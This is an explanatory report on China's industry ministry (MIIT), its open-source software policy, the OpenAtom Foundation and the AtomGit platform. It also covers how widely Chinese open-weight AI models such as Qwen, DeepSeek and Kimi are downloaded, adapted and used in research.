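# China's industry ministry (MIIT), open-source policy and open-weight AI models

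## What is MIIT, and why does it promote open source?

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is the Chinese central government ministry that plans and promotes manufacturing, electronics, software and telecommunications. It has promoted open-source software, whose code anyone may use, change and share, since before the current wave of AI models. It now also promotes Chinese AI models that anyone can download. The newsletter chinapolicy counts seven Chinese models among the world's top ten open-source models.

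The ministry has more direct power over some industries than over others. Telecommunications companies need a licence to operate, and MIIT decides which of them may test certain new services. Ministry spokesman Xie Cun said at a press conference in October 2026 that there were 204,000 licensed companies, according to *工信部答每经问：深入推进“人工智能+软件”行动* (周, 2026) in the National Business Daily. Two private firms also had permission to try out satellite links for connected devices. In software, MIIT relies more on encouragement. It publishes plans, backs technical standards, selects projects to promote and helps steer public money towards them.

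Other bodies make several of the decisions that matter for AI models. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content. A company must complete a security assessment and register with the CAC before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls. The Ministry of Science and Technology steers state research programmes and, with MOFCOM, issues the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. MIIT can encourage a company to publish a model, but the CAC controls the registration of a public chatbot built on it, and MOFCOM handles any export licence.

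### Open source and open weights

Programmers write software as source code, in languages that people can read. Companies that sell proprietary software usually keep this code to themselves. Open-source developers publish it under a licence that lets others use, alter and share it. Most modern software contains some open-source code. In 2021 Wang Weiwei, then head of the ministry's software industry division, said that nearly 90% of Chinese software companies used open-source technology, according to the ministry's newspaper, 中国电子报 (China Electronics News, 2021). *Open-Source Technology and PRC National Strategy* (Cheung, 2024) cites a 2021 estimate by an official at one of MIIT's research centres that virtually every program of more than a thousand lines relied on open-source components.

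Besides code, an AI model has weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and train it further for a particular job. A model is "open-weight" if its developer lets people download the weights, even if the developer keeps the training data and training code private.

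An open-weight release gives outsiders less than an open-source program does. A programmer can read source code to see why a program behaves as it does, and can use it to rebuild the program. With an open-weight release, people can use and modify the finished model, but they cannot read the weights as they would source code, or repeat the training without the data and the code.

Chinese officials nonetheless call these models "open source", and many Western companies use the term just as loosely. In November 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gu Yekai, a reporter for the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, wrote in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) that for AI models the term "primarily refers to 'open weights'", unlike in traditional software. Gu did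 not explain why the older term remained in use. One likely reason is that MIIT handles the models as part of its existing open-source programme. In July 2026, its spokeswoman Tao Qing listed model downloads and code projects together as signs of a growing "open-source ecosystem" (徐, *工业和信息化部：基础软件持续突破 涌现出一批创新成果*, 2026).

### Dependence, sanctions and cost

Americans maintain and host many of the open-source tools that Chinese developers rely on. Cheung traces Chinese officials' concern about this dependence to 2020, when geopolitical tensions made reliance on Western platforms look dangerous. That year, a Huawei executive warned that China's software industry would remain vulnerable without its own open-source infrastructure.

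Chinese writers had already made the argument about AI in particular. Most developers build and train AI models with two code libraries, PyTorch, created by Meta, and TensorFlow, created by Google. Writing about these libraries in 2019 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, the science journalist Zhao Guangli worried that American companies would lead the core technology and set its rules. In 2021 Wang Xiaodong, a department head at the state's National Information Centre, argued that Google's engineers have an advantage that outside users cannot match, however open the code is, because Google designs TensorFlow and its own AI chips to fit each other.

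These figures from chinapolicy give a sense of the scale:

| Purpose | US-built tool | Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Building and training AI models | PyTorch and TensorFlow: about 64% of Chinese developer usage, combined | Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore: about 11% each |
| Hosting code | GitHub: about 150 million users | Gitee: about 14 million users |
| Hosting AI models | Hugging Face: more than 2 million models | ModelScope: about 170,000 models |
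| Running large cloud applications | Kubernetes: about 70% of the Chinese market | No full replacement; Chinese firms supply tools and support around it |

The shares for AI libraries and for Kubernetes are the best evidence of dependence, because they measure what people in China use. The hosting figures are weaker evidence. GitHub serves the whole world, so its lead over Gitee does not show how many Chinese programmers depend on it.

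Even under sanctions, Chinese companies could keep running copies of open-source software they already have, such as Kubernetes. But Wang Xiaodong warned that GitHub falls under US jurisdiction, and that a sanctions decision could cut off access to updates overnight. Chinese users would then have to fix security flaws and add new features themselves, and their versions would gradually diverge from those used elsewhere.

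Promoting open source can address China's dependence on it, because an open licence lets a country build its own version of the software without asking permission. Huawei did this with openEuler, a Linux-based operating system for servers. According to chinapolicy, openEuler accounted for 57.3% of new server operating systems installed in China in 2025, up from 50.2% a year earlier. Officials also encourage developers to keep contributing to foreign platforms, which brings free material and some influence, while the domestic platforms serve as a backup.

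The other motive is cost. Companies that need the same basic software can share the work instead of each paying for its own version. The computer scientist Gao Wen argued in *Qiushi* in February 2025 that open source helped make the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek popular because developers could adapt them without bearing the full cost of training. The display manufacturer BOE, for instance, told the *People's Daily* that it had built its factory model on Chinese open models and added its own production data.

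Most of the people who name PyTorch or GitHub as a threat are advisers and journalists, while the ministry's leaders tend to speak more generally. 中国电子报 (2026) reports that when minister Li Lecheng visited one of MIIT's research centres in March 2026, he repeated President Xi Jinping's line that self-reliance in science and technology is the key to becoming a strong modern country. He also asked the centre to help make supply chains more resilient. It is reasonable to count concern about dependence among the ministry's motives, but the detailed arguments about it come largely from outside the ministry.

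### The 2021 software plan

MIIT set out its own case in its five-year plan for the software industry (2021 to 2025), which officials presented on 30 November 2021. The plan, 工业和信息化部's *“十四五”软件和信息技术服务业发展规划*, opens with the industry's achievements from 2016 to 2020, including a near doubling of revenue, and then turns to its weaknesses. Supply chains were fragile and at risk of breaking, the country lacked some core technologies, and Chinese products sat at the middle and low end of the market. Other industries did not use software widely or deeply enough. Software companies were small, scattered and not competitive enough internationally. The ministry also complained that people still valued hardware over software, that skilled staff were scarce and that intellectual property needed better protection.

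None of these weaknesses is specific to open source, which the ministry discussed separately as a trend that China should join. It called open source the dominant way of innovating in software worldwide, compared it to a library of standard parts, and described it as a new arena of industrial competition. Cheung reads the plan as stressing the role of open source in coping with economic and trade difficulties. The text supports this only indirectly, because the ministry did not explicitly connect its warning about supply chains to its passage on open source.

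The tasks give a better idea of what the ministry thought was missing. It wanted to:

- develop Chinese open-source foundations, which look after projects on behalf of many contributors (the OpenAtom Foundation, set up in 2020, was the first);
- build platforms for hosting code;
- have leading companies start projects in fields such as operating systems, cloud computing, AI and autonomous driving;
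- draft open-source licences that comply with Chinese law, and arrange for someone to hold projects' intellectual property;
- check open-source components for security problems;
- give Chinese companies more influence in open-source organisations abroad.

The ministry attached no budget to this list. The financial measures applied to software companies in general, and the most valuable came from the State Council, China's cabinet. Under a 2020 policy, key software companies pay no corporate income tax for five years and a reduced rate of 10% after that, whether or not they publish their code.

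AI was a small part of the plan. MIIT named it as one field for open-source projects and promised support for algorithm libraries and open AI platforms. The plan did not mention large language models or publishing model weights.

### What happened to the 2025 targets

The revenue target is the easiest to check. MIIT wanted larger software companies to earn more than 14 trillion yuan in 2025, up from 8.16 trillion in 2020, with average growth of at least 12% a year. Ministry data in Xinhua's *China's software industry revenues surge 13.2 pct in 2025* (2026) put the industry's actual revenue at 15.48 trillion yuan (about $2.2 trillion). Growth therefore averaged roughly 13.7% a year, and the industry exceeded both targets. However, this is poor evidence of success in open source, because information technology services brought in 10.64 trillion yuan of the total and a company's sales count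 the same whether its code is open or closed.

The ministry also set two targets for open source itself. One was to cultivate more than ten "high-quality" projects. According to Tao Qing, the national open-source foundation had taken in more than 50 projects for incubation by July 2026. The target could be considered met on that number alone, but incubation is an early stage of support, and the plan doesn't define "high-quality". A stricter assessment would depend on how many of the projects have users and contributors beyond the company that started them.

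The other target was to build two or three open-source communities with international influence, and the evidence for this one is weaker. The ministry did not say how it would measure influence. One sensible test would be the share of contributors from outside China, but most of the available numbers measure how widely the software is used. OpenHarmony, an operating system that began at Huawei, runs on more than 1.35 billion devices by the ministry's count, and openEuler leads the market for new servers in China, but a project can be very large at home and matter little abroad. In 2021 Wang Weiwei noted that China had the second-largest number of developers in international open-source communities. That figure counts Chinese programmers who joined other people's communities, so it doesn't measure progress towards building Chinese ones.

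The strongest sign of international reach is the number of downloads of Chinese open AI models, which Tao Qing put at more than 10 billion worldwide by July 2026. But downloading a model does not mean joining a community that develops it, and MIIT had not planned for these models in 2021. There is therefore still no proof that the communities target has been met.

Fast growth also did not fix the weakness that the ministry had listed first. *我国新一代信息技术产业发展回顾与展望* (邬, 余 and colleagues, 2026) reviewed China's information technology industries from 2015 to 2025 and concluded that the country still depended on others for high-end software.

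### Plans for 2026 to 2030

MIIT does not appear to have published a successor to the software plan as of early December 2026. In July its chief engineer, Wang Weiming, promised a series of plans for individual industries and topics, according to 第一财经's *工信部：将印发实施工信领域行业、专题“十五五”规划* (2026). Several have followed. Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026) describes one for telecommunications, and Lexis China's *Plan for Promoting the Development of Small and Medium-sized Enterprises* (2026) describes one for smaller businesses, which MIIT issued with nine other departments. When a reporter asked Xie Cun in October how the ministry would develop industrial software up to 2030, he referred to its "AI + software" programme and did not mention a five-year software plan.

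Shanghai has its own software plan for 2026 to 2030. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai outlines software and information services plan through 2030* (2026) gives a goal of 4 trillion yuan in output for the local industry. Nationally, CGTN (2026) reports that the China Software Industry Association expects the industry to pass 20 trillion yuan during the period, though this is a trade body's forecast, not a government target.

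The closest thing to a successor is the "AI + software" action plan, which MIIT issued on 11 September 2026. *软件产业迎利好！工信部：到2028年培育一批高水平智能编程工具和智能开发平台* (张, 2026) reports that the plan's open-source goals are to incubate at least five high-quality projects by 2028 and to make "positive progress" on open-source communities. The yearly pace for projects is about the same as before, since the earlier target was more than ten in five years and the new one covers a little over two years. The action plan is narrower, since it concerns AI in the software industry and not the industry as a whole. The bigger change is that the goal for communities no longer includes a number or a stated level of international influence.

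Officials still pursue the international aim. In June 2026, vice minister Xiong Jijun said that MIIT would encourage Chinese companies to take a deeper part in governing open source worldwide and would support leading foreign projects and developers in coming to China. *我国将加快推进开源体系建设* (周, 2026) also reports that he called for new business models to turn community code into commercial products, which was not among the open-source tasks of 2021. AI has also become a higher priority. *工信部：推动开源生态建设，特别是人工智能领域的开源将持续发力* (第一财经, 2026) reports that in August department head Liu Yulin singled out AI as the field where the ministry's open-source work would continue with particular force.

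## How does MIIT work through the OpenAtom Foundation?

MIIT does much of its open-source work through the OpenAtom Foundation, a nonprofit in Beijing. Like the Linux Foundation and the Apache Software Foundation in the United States, it holds projects' trademarks, provides legal and technical help, and sets rules for how contributors make decisions.

### How the ministry and companies set it up

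MIIT started preparing to set up the foundation in June 2019 with Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the server maker Inspur, according to 河套网's *Shenzhen OpenAtom Open Source Technology Service Center* (2021), a page on the website of a Shenzhen technology zone. MIIT's leaders approved the proposal that December. The Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers national charities, gave its approval in January 2020, and the foundation received its registration certificate on 12 June. The phone makers Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, the security company 360 and China Merchants Bank joined the original five companies on its first council.

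Companies support the OpenAtom Foundation through donations. It lists Huawei, Alibaba, Inspur and the state-owned China Southern Power Grid among its top-tier donors, along with one large American company, Intel.

### Is MIIT the foundation's legal supervisor?

The State Council's regulations on foundations, in force since June 2004, divide oversight between two bodies. The Ministry of Civil Affairs inspects national foundations every year and can punish them or cancel their registration. The other body is the "supervising unit" (业务主管单位), usually a government department that works in the foundation's field. Under the regulations, which ChinaFile has published in Chinese and English, a foundation needs its supervising unit's agreement to:

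- register in the first place;
- change its charter;
- submit its annual report to the Ministry of Civil Affairs.

The supervising unit also guides and monitors the foundation's activities and helps investigate violations, but the regulations do not let it appoint the chair or choose projects. The foundation's board elects the chair by a two-thirds majority of the directors present.

MIIT is probably the OpenAtom Foundation's supervising unit, though its exact legal title is uncertain. The ministry's leaders approved the proposal just before the Ministry of Civil Affairs did, the order the regulations require. But *OpenHarmony 2.0 运营者开放原子开源基金会发布孵化项目毕业标准 v1.0* (骑士, 2021) calls the ministry the foundation's "guidance unit" (业务指导单位), a term that does not appear in the regulations. Some Chinese nonprofits also register without a supervising unit. In Shanghai, industry departments only give opinions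 on such organisations during the annual inspection, according to 上海市民政局's *关于开展本市社会团体、社会服务机构、基金会2025年度检查和年度报告的公告* (2025).

### Former officials in charge

The ministry's influence is easier to see in the foundation's leadership. The board elected Xie Shaofeng as chair in March 2026. Xie had been MIIT's chief engineer and had run two of its departments, including the one responsible for software. Secretary-general Cheng Xiaoming, who manages the foundation's daily work, was previously a deputy director of the ministry's General Office, according to OpenAtom Foundation's *About Us*. Cheng had also chaired the foundation after succeeding Sun Wenlong, another former MIIT official, in 2024. The regulations bar serving officials from these posts, but not former ones.

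Ten of the OpenAtom Foundation's twelve directors come from Chinese companies, and the four vice-chairs work for Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Inspur. The company directors have enough votes to overrule the other two directors, both former officials, but they have chosen three chairs in a row from MIIT, on which their companies depend for licences, standards and support.

The Communist Party also has a presence in the foundation. Cheung points out that the foundation's Party branch reports to the Party committee of an MIIT personnel centre, that a third of its employees were Party members in 2022, and that its charter accepts the Party's leadership. That reporting line is good evidence of a tie to the ministry, but the charter is weaker evidence because the Ministry of Civil Affairs' model charter tells charitable foundations in general to set up Party organisations and practise "socialist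 core values".

MIIT has also used the foundation for specific policies. In 2022, when the National People's Congress asked about mobile operating systems, the ministry cited its support for open-source foundations, beginning with OpenAtom, and said it would encourage Huawei to speed up important projects. Jin Zhuanglong, then the minister, spoke at the foundation's conference in 2024, according to Trivium China's *Jin Zhuanglong talks open source software* (2024). The same year, MIIT's news centre helped run the foundation's programming competition. In its plan for the competition's car software contest, Chongqing's economy and information technology commission proposed a top challenge on replacing foreign products such as QNX, a car operating system.

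### openEuler, from Huawei to state buyers

The server operating system openEuler is the foundation's clearest success. Huawei developed EulerOS for its own products, then created an open-source community around it. Huawei later handed openEuler to the foundation, which offers to hold a project's intellectual property so that no outside party can disrupt its development.

A project then goes through incubation, a trial period in which the foundation provides legal advice, publicity and technical services. A committee of engineers, most of them from companies, decides which projects enter and which graduate. Under the standard the foundation published in 2021, outsiders must be able to find a project's code easily and build the software with common tools. The project must also keep a full history of changes so that people can rebuild every released version. The foundation archives abandoned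 projects.

OpenAtom Foundation's *Open Source Projects* lists only two graduated projects, openEuler and OpenHarmony, both of which came from Huawei.

Standards then help reassure buyers. Government offices and state-owned companies want to know what a licence obliges them to do, and whether they can legally combine code under different licences. A national standard on open-source licences, in force since March 2025, sets out common terms for both questions. The standard is voluntary, and China's market regulator and standards administration issued it, not MIIT. But the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which does much of the practical work on software standards, is part of MIIT. In 2024 CESI certified that OpenHarmony met the international standard for managing open-source licences, according to OpenChain Project's *OpenHarmony Announces Third-Party Certification to ISO/IEC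 5230 in Partnership with CESI* (2024). chinapolicy argues that passing through the foundation makes a project easier for CESI to standardise, and so easier for state-owned companies to buy.

As of July 2023, China had no formal national policy on using open-source software in public administration, according to the *Open Source Software Country Intelligence Report* (Thévenet, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2023). Local governments were more direct. Shenzhen's plan for 2023 to 2025, for example, called for government bodies and state-owned companies to use the two systems that originated at Huawei in public projects, from water supply to schools and hospitals. By 2024, state-owned companies in energy, telecommunications and finance had also adopted openEuler.

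openEuler's share of new server installations in China then grew by about seven percentage points in 2025. It is hard to say how much of this growth the foundation caused. Huawei had a strong commercial interest in promoting the system, and customers had reasons of their own to move away from foreign software. The foundation may have made the choice easier for buyers who did not want to depend on Huawei alone.

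### Does the foundation make projects more independent?

The main argument for the foundation is that it reduces any single company's control over a project. If Huawei owned openEuler outright, it could change the licence of future versions or neglect features that its competitors need, so Alibaba and Tencent would have little reason to contribute. A neutral owner reduces this risk.

But a company that gives up ownership can keep control by employing most of the people who write the code. The foundation says in its description of its board that the software company Chinasoft ranks first in code contributions to OpenHarmony among suppliers "excluding Huawei", which suggests that Huawei still contributes the most. Another large contributor, Shenzhen Kaihong, has contributed more than 2.8 million lines of code, and its chief executive led the development of HarmonyOS at Huawei.

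Huawei's competitors have kept their own server operating systems instead of uniting behind openEuler. Tencent has offered one to the foundation, and so has a community led by Alibaba and the software company UnionTech. Both systems are on the foundation's list of projects preparing for incubation, which shows that the foundation is open to Huawei's competitors.

Critics object that the foundation replaces dependence on companies with dependence on the state. Open source traditionally relies on volunteers and companies that join because a project is useful to them, wherever they are. Cheung argues that the foundation presents itself as neutral while serving a national strategy. The foundation's stated mission supports this argument, since it includes giving Chinese companies more say in how open source is governed worldwide. Cheung also worries that foreign contributions could help China's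 military, but offers less evidence for this.

OpenHarmony has attracted some international cooperation. The Eclipse Foundation, a large Western open-source organisation, built its operating system Oniro on it. Foreign developers can also take the code and develop it separately, which limits the power MIIT and Huawei have over them. They have much less say within the foundation, because its board has no directors from foreign companies.

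Some Chinese open-source groups operate without close ties to MIIT. The community group Kaiyuanshe, which has published a survey of the field almost every year since 2015, describes itself as completely neutral in its *China Open-Source Annual Report*. A group like this can be more independent of the government, but it is less able to help a project win state customers. The OpenAtom Foundation's closeness to MIIT is therefore its main attraction for Chinese companies, though it is also the foundation's main weakness as an international organisation.

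### AtomGit and its competitors

Open-source projects also need a website where people can store code, report faults and propose changes. After Microsoft-owned GitHub restricted some users, MIIT held a tender in 2020 for a Chinese hosting platform. A group led by the company behind Gitee won it.

The OpenAtom Foundation now promotes a second platform, AtomGit. It relaunched the site on 28 October 2025 along with a new community for AI models and data, according to Pandaily's *New AI Community Launches with Full Support for Domestic GPUs and NPUs* (2025). Its partners included Alibaba Cloud, the developer network CSDN and an institute of the state-owned defence electronics group CETC. One selling point is support for Chinese AI chips.

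AtomGit is also absorbing GitCode, a platform that CSDN and Huawei Cloud launched in 2023. AtomGit is the foundation's platform, but GitCode told users in a notice that a Chongqing company operates AtomGit. CSDN's founder sits on the foundation's board, and the head of GitCode sits on its technical committee.

The openEuler community has moved its work to AtomGit, with some difficulty. In January 2026, openEuler (2026) reported that the site had marked some proposed changes as accepted although their code had never reached the project. Engineers reopened and merged them, but five conflicted with newer code, so the team had to contact the contributors. A week later, openEuler announced that AtomGit now supported French phone numbers, a small improvement that suggests the site was not yet fully ready for foreign contributors.

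Gitee and Alibaba's ModelScope remain less than a tenth the size of GitHub and Hugging Face, and Gitee has added only about 2 million users since late 2023. These totals are a poor measure of quality, since many accounts are inactive and many models are minor variations on others. But size still helps a hosting site attract developers, who go where they expect to find users and collaborators. Chinese companies that want a worldwide audience therefore have good reason to keep publishing on GitHub and Hugging Face, whatever MIIT does for AtomGit.

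### The foundation's role in AI models

None of the leading Chinese AI models is a foundation project. DeepSeek releases its own models, Alibaba releases Qwen and Moonshot AI releases Kimi. The foundation's AI projects are more specialised and include OpenLoong, for humanoid robots; OpenLET, a dataset for training robots; and Carsmos, for self-driving car software.

People may be able to download a well-known model from AtomGit, but this would not give the foundation any control over it. The company that trained the model would still choose its licence and decide whether to release the next version.

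Alibaba helped to found OpenAtom, is one of its largest donors and holds a vice-chair's seat, yet it has not donated Qwen to the foundation. One likely reason is that a new version of a large model such as Qwen requires a long and expensive training run, which one company plans and pays for, whereas thousands of people can each improve a small part of an operating system such as openEuler. A foundation that coordinates outside contributors therefore has less to offer Qwen.

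The foundation may have more influence over the sites that distribute models. It is helping to draft a national standard on technical requirements for open-source model platforms, alongside CESI, Alibaba Cloud and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. The foundation and Alibaba both have their own platforms, so they are helping to write requirements for themselves and their competitors. This is common in technical standards, where the companies with the most expertise often have the most to gain. The draft was still under review in mid-2026, and compliance would be voluntary. The standard could still become important if state-owned companies decide to download models only from platforms that meet it.

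## What has MIIT done for open-weight models, and how much did it matter?

MIIT has often praised China's open-weight models, but its main measures to support them date from 2026, after the models had spread around the world. Most of the help is indirect, such as cheaper computing power for startups and a Chinese site for publishing models. The companies' commercial interests explain more of the models' success than MIIT's support does, although public spending on education and infrastructure also helped.

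### What officials have said

Minister Li Lecheng told reporters on 5 March 2026 that Chinese companies' open-source models ranked first in the world by downloads and had made AI cheaper and easier to adopt. Xinhua's *China's AI ecosystem leads global adoption, powers innovation drive* (2026) also mentions DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, but in its own paragraph on usage data rather than in Li's remarks.

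In July, Li spoke at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva. According to The Star's *Chinese AI models gain global users*, he talked about technical standards and helping developing countries build AI. It was Mathias Gabrysch, of the telecommunications alliance GTI, who brought up DeepSeek there and called China's open models a contribution to the "global public good".

On 20 July, chief engineer Wang Weiming announced the ministry's figure of more than 10 billion downloads. *工信部：人工智能开源大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (陈, 2026) names no companies and does not explain how the ministry counted the downloads. On 26 August, vice minister Xin Guobin said Chinese open models offered good value and that more users worldwide were choosing them first.

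None of these officials named DeepSeek or Qwen in their reported remarks, although MIIT sometimes names companies, as it did with Huawei in 2022. Talking about Chinese models as a group makes them sound like a national achievement, though separate companies built them and decided to publish them.

### What the ministry did in 2026

The "AI + software" plan is the most detailed of the year's measures. MIIT signed it on 2 September and sent it to provincial industry departments, which must carry it out. In the clause on open source, the ministry wants companies to publish coding tools, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and AI features for ordinary software. It also wants important projects to launch in the Chinese AI open-source community, with help from the national open-source foundation, and universities, research institutes and companies to count open-source work when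 they assess researchers.

These are requests, since MIIT promises to "guide" companies and does not threaten those that keep their work private. The change to how institutions assess researchers could have more effect, because a researcher who needs publications for promotion has little reason to spend months maintaining a model for others. In 2025, a national AI policy had already encouraged academic institutions to give credit for open-source work.

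The ministry's deadlines are loose. It had aimed to have open-source communities with international influence by 2025. The plan's 2028 goal for open-source communities doesn't mention international influence, and its 2030 goals call for "several" internationally influential communities, without giving an exact number.

MIIT attached little money to these measures. It encourages local governments to spend existing funds on software companies that adopt AI coding tools, with priority for those that get good results. Publishing a model does not earn a company that priority. The ministry also promises better computing services and datasets. Affordable computing power and good data are still weak points for the industry, according to *促进软件产业就业友好发展，工信部发布AI+软件实施方案* (祝, 2026). Li Bo, the OpenAtom Foundation's deputy secretary-general, said the foundation would connect its community to coding tools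 and cloud services so that developers could upload, download and run models in one place.

MIIT's plan for AI startups from 2026 to 2028 would help model developers more directly. Daily News' *China's MIIT Unveils Action Plan to Support AI Startups and AtomGit Ecosystem* describes subsidised computing power, shared through a national platform, and open datasets from fields such as manufacturing and biomedicine. The ministry wants to cultivate more than 10,000 innovative small and medium-sized companies and encourages developers to put their open models on AtomGit, the foundation's hosting platform. Daily News does not report how much the subsidies are worth or who will pay for them, and it does not mention any requirement to publish on AtomGit to receive them. Such a requirement would give MIIT real influence over startups but matter much less to Alibaba, which has its own cloud business.

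At the press conference on 26 August, Liu Yulin singled out AI as a priority for open source. Liu also promised more training in open source and wider use of open operating systems and datasets in factories, but announced no budget or deadline.

Provinces have been more specific about money. A Guangdong scheme refunds up to 30% of the running costs of open-source communities and support centres for AI and robotics, according to a notice published by the Shantou city government. Each can receive at most 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), and the province will support no more than five. The money could pay for servers and events, but it is not meant to cover training a large model.

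### How many people use the models?

A download count is the number of times computers have fetched a model's files from a hosting site, not the number of users. One company's servers may fetch the same model repeatedly, while another company may download it once and serve millions of customers. Small, specialised models can also outrank famous ones. In late 2025, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face was a ByteDance model for captioning videos, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

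Two published figures for China's share of downloads differ widely. *China leads global AI development with its open-weight models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that researchers at MIT and Hugging Face put the share at 17.1% between August 2024 and August 2025, just ahead of the American share of 15.8%. A year later, Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cited Hugging Face data that put Chinese models at 41% of downloads over the previous year.

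Some of the increase is probably real. Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face in September 2025, after the earlier study ended. But the choice of what to count can matter just as much. In the earlier study, about two thirds of downloads were of models from neither Chinese nor American developers. Excluding these would have raised the Chinese share from 17.1% to 52%. Xinhua does not explain which models the 41% covers, so the two figures don't show that China's share more than doubled in a year.

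The ministry's figure of 10 billion downloads is even harder to check. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) charts cumulative downloads on Hugging Face, where Qwen led the major model families with less than 400 million by October 2025. The total Wang Weiming gave nine months later was at least 25 times Qwen's. He may have included many smaller models and other hosting sites, and downloads were growing fast, but nobody can tell how much each contributed without knowing his method.

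Download counts have also become a goal in themselves. When Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) invited companies to nominate open-source AI products in 2025, it required at least 10,000 downloads. That gives small developers a reason to inflate their numbers, though the threshold is far too low for this to affect a total in the billions.

### Models built on Chinese models

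Derivative models are better evidence of use, because someone has to modify the original to make one, for example by training it further on medical records or compressing it to run on a laptop. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese models and their descendants made up 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025. Luong found that Qwen alone had more than 100,000 derivatives by the end of that year.

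Many of these derivatives are trivial, and a compressed copy counts as much as a model that took months of specialist training. The total also leaves out derivatives that companies keep private. *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (吴, 2026) describes individual cases, which are therefore more informative than the totals. Harvey, an American legal AI company, spent about two months training Moonshot's Kimi K3 on simulated legal work, and the resulting model fully completed nearly twice as many legal tasks as the original. The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on an earlier version of Kimi. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, did not start from a Chinese model, but it largely followed DeepSeek's design and used Kimi to generate some of its training data. Download and derivative counts would not include this kind of influence.

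The more dramatic claim that 80% of American AI startups use Chinese open models deserves less weight. Luong traces it to a rough estimate by one partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By August 2026, *中国开源大模型海外救场，国产AI何以领跑全球？* (唐, 文 and 刘) was presenting a similar figure as data from an American investment institution.

### What scientists use

The most careful evidence on the use of open-weight models comes from scientific papers. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Dunivin searched the full text of about 21 million articles for the names of AI models. Because "Llama" can also mean an animal and many papers mention a model without using it, Dunivin trained software to identify actual use. In tests, it was right about 89% of the time. Another filter removed papers whose authors used a chatbot only for tasks such as editing their writing. This left 157,446 papers from January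 2023 to June 2026.

Dunivin then separated papers that used one family of models from papers that used several. A researcher who compares models will include many of them as a matter of course, but a researcher who uses only one has made a choice. These are the shares for the first half of 2026:

| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
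| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |

Qwen is now almost as common as GPT in papers that compare model families, but only half as common in papers that use a single family. GPT's share of those single-family papers has still fallen a lot since 2023, when it was 80.9%.

The choice also depends heavily on where researchers work, and much of Qwen's success in science is in China. After adjusting for other differences between papers, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. Among papers with no visible link to China, 9.2% used a Chinese open-weight model and 18.5% used one from elsewhere.

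*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) concludes instead that Chinese and American researchers engage with Chinese models at broadly similar rates. Both findings can be true if American researchers often test or discuss Qwen but rely on other models for their own work. Dunivin's analysis is the better guide to reliance because it separates use from mention and looks at papers where researchers chose one model family.

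### Why did companies publish their weights?

Timing is the best argument against giving MIIT much of the credit. DeepSeek published its R1 model, which made Chinese AI famous abroad, in January 2025, and Qwen overtook Llama that September. MIIT issued the "AI + software" plan a year later. Its older open-source programme may have made publishing more respectable, but in 2021 the ministry had not planned for large language models.

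Companies had their own reasons to publish weights, even though doing so is expensive. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, told Jiang that a company that opens its weights is giving away the computing power and electricity it used for training. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Alibaba hopes that people who try Qwen will buy its cloud services. Researchers at smaller companies gain standing in the global AI community, and a popular free model can attract staff and investors. Rivals then feel pressure to follow. Baidu began publishing weights in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models. It is still uncertain whether these benefits will bring in enough money to pay for future models.

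Government support varied from company to company. Meinhardt and colleagues find that DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund, succeeded with little or no direct state help, and that Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a meeting only after its V3 model had attracted attention. Z.ai, by contrast, had state investors. All the Chinese developers could hire engineers trained through decades of Chinese public spending on education and research. Other parts of the government paid for much of this support, so it is evidence for the importance of the Chinese state more than of MIIT.

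Luong gives the state a larger role. In the "two loops" argument, China gains from open models in two ways that reinforce each other:

- Developers adapt a published model and share their improvements, which leads to better models and more users.
- Factories and robot makers install these cheap models and collect data from their work, which companies can use to train better models for industry.

Luong thinks government policy speeds up both through subsidies for AI use, cheap electricity for data centres and rules that encourage companies to treat data as an asset. American chip controls do little to stop the gains in factories, because a small model that inspects products does not need the most advanced chips.

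There is good evidence for the exchange between developers. DeepSeek trained a version of Qwen to imitate R1's reasoning, and ByteDance built its captioning model on Qwen. The evidence from factories is weaker. Luong describes one in Guangdong that used AI inspection to cut repair rates by 20%, which shows that the technology saved money but not that the factory's data improved anyone else's model. A factory has good reasons to keep such data private, and Luong quotes a co-founder of Z.ai who complained that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered". Luong also leaves open whether China chose openness or had to adapt to a shortage of chips. The paper therefore gives a better explanation of how the government can benefit from companies' decisions to publish than of why they made them.

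### Chips and prices

Limited access to chips could push companies towards openness, because a company without enough chips to serve millions of customers can publish its model and let others run it. Chinese developers also have reason to prefer models that a foreign supplier cannot switch off.

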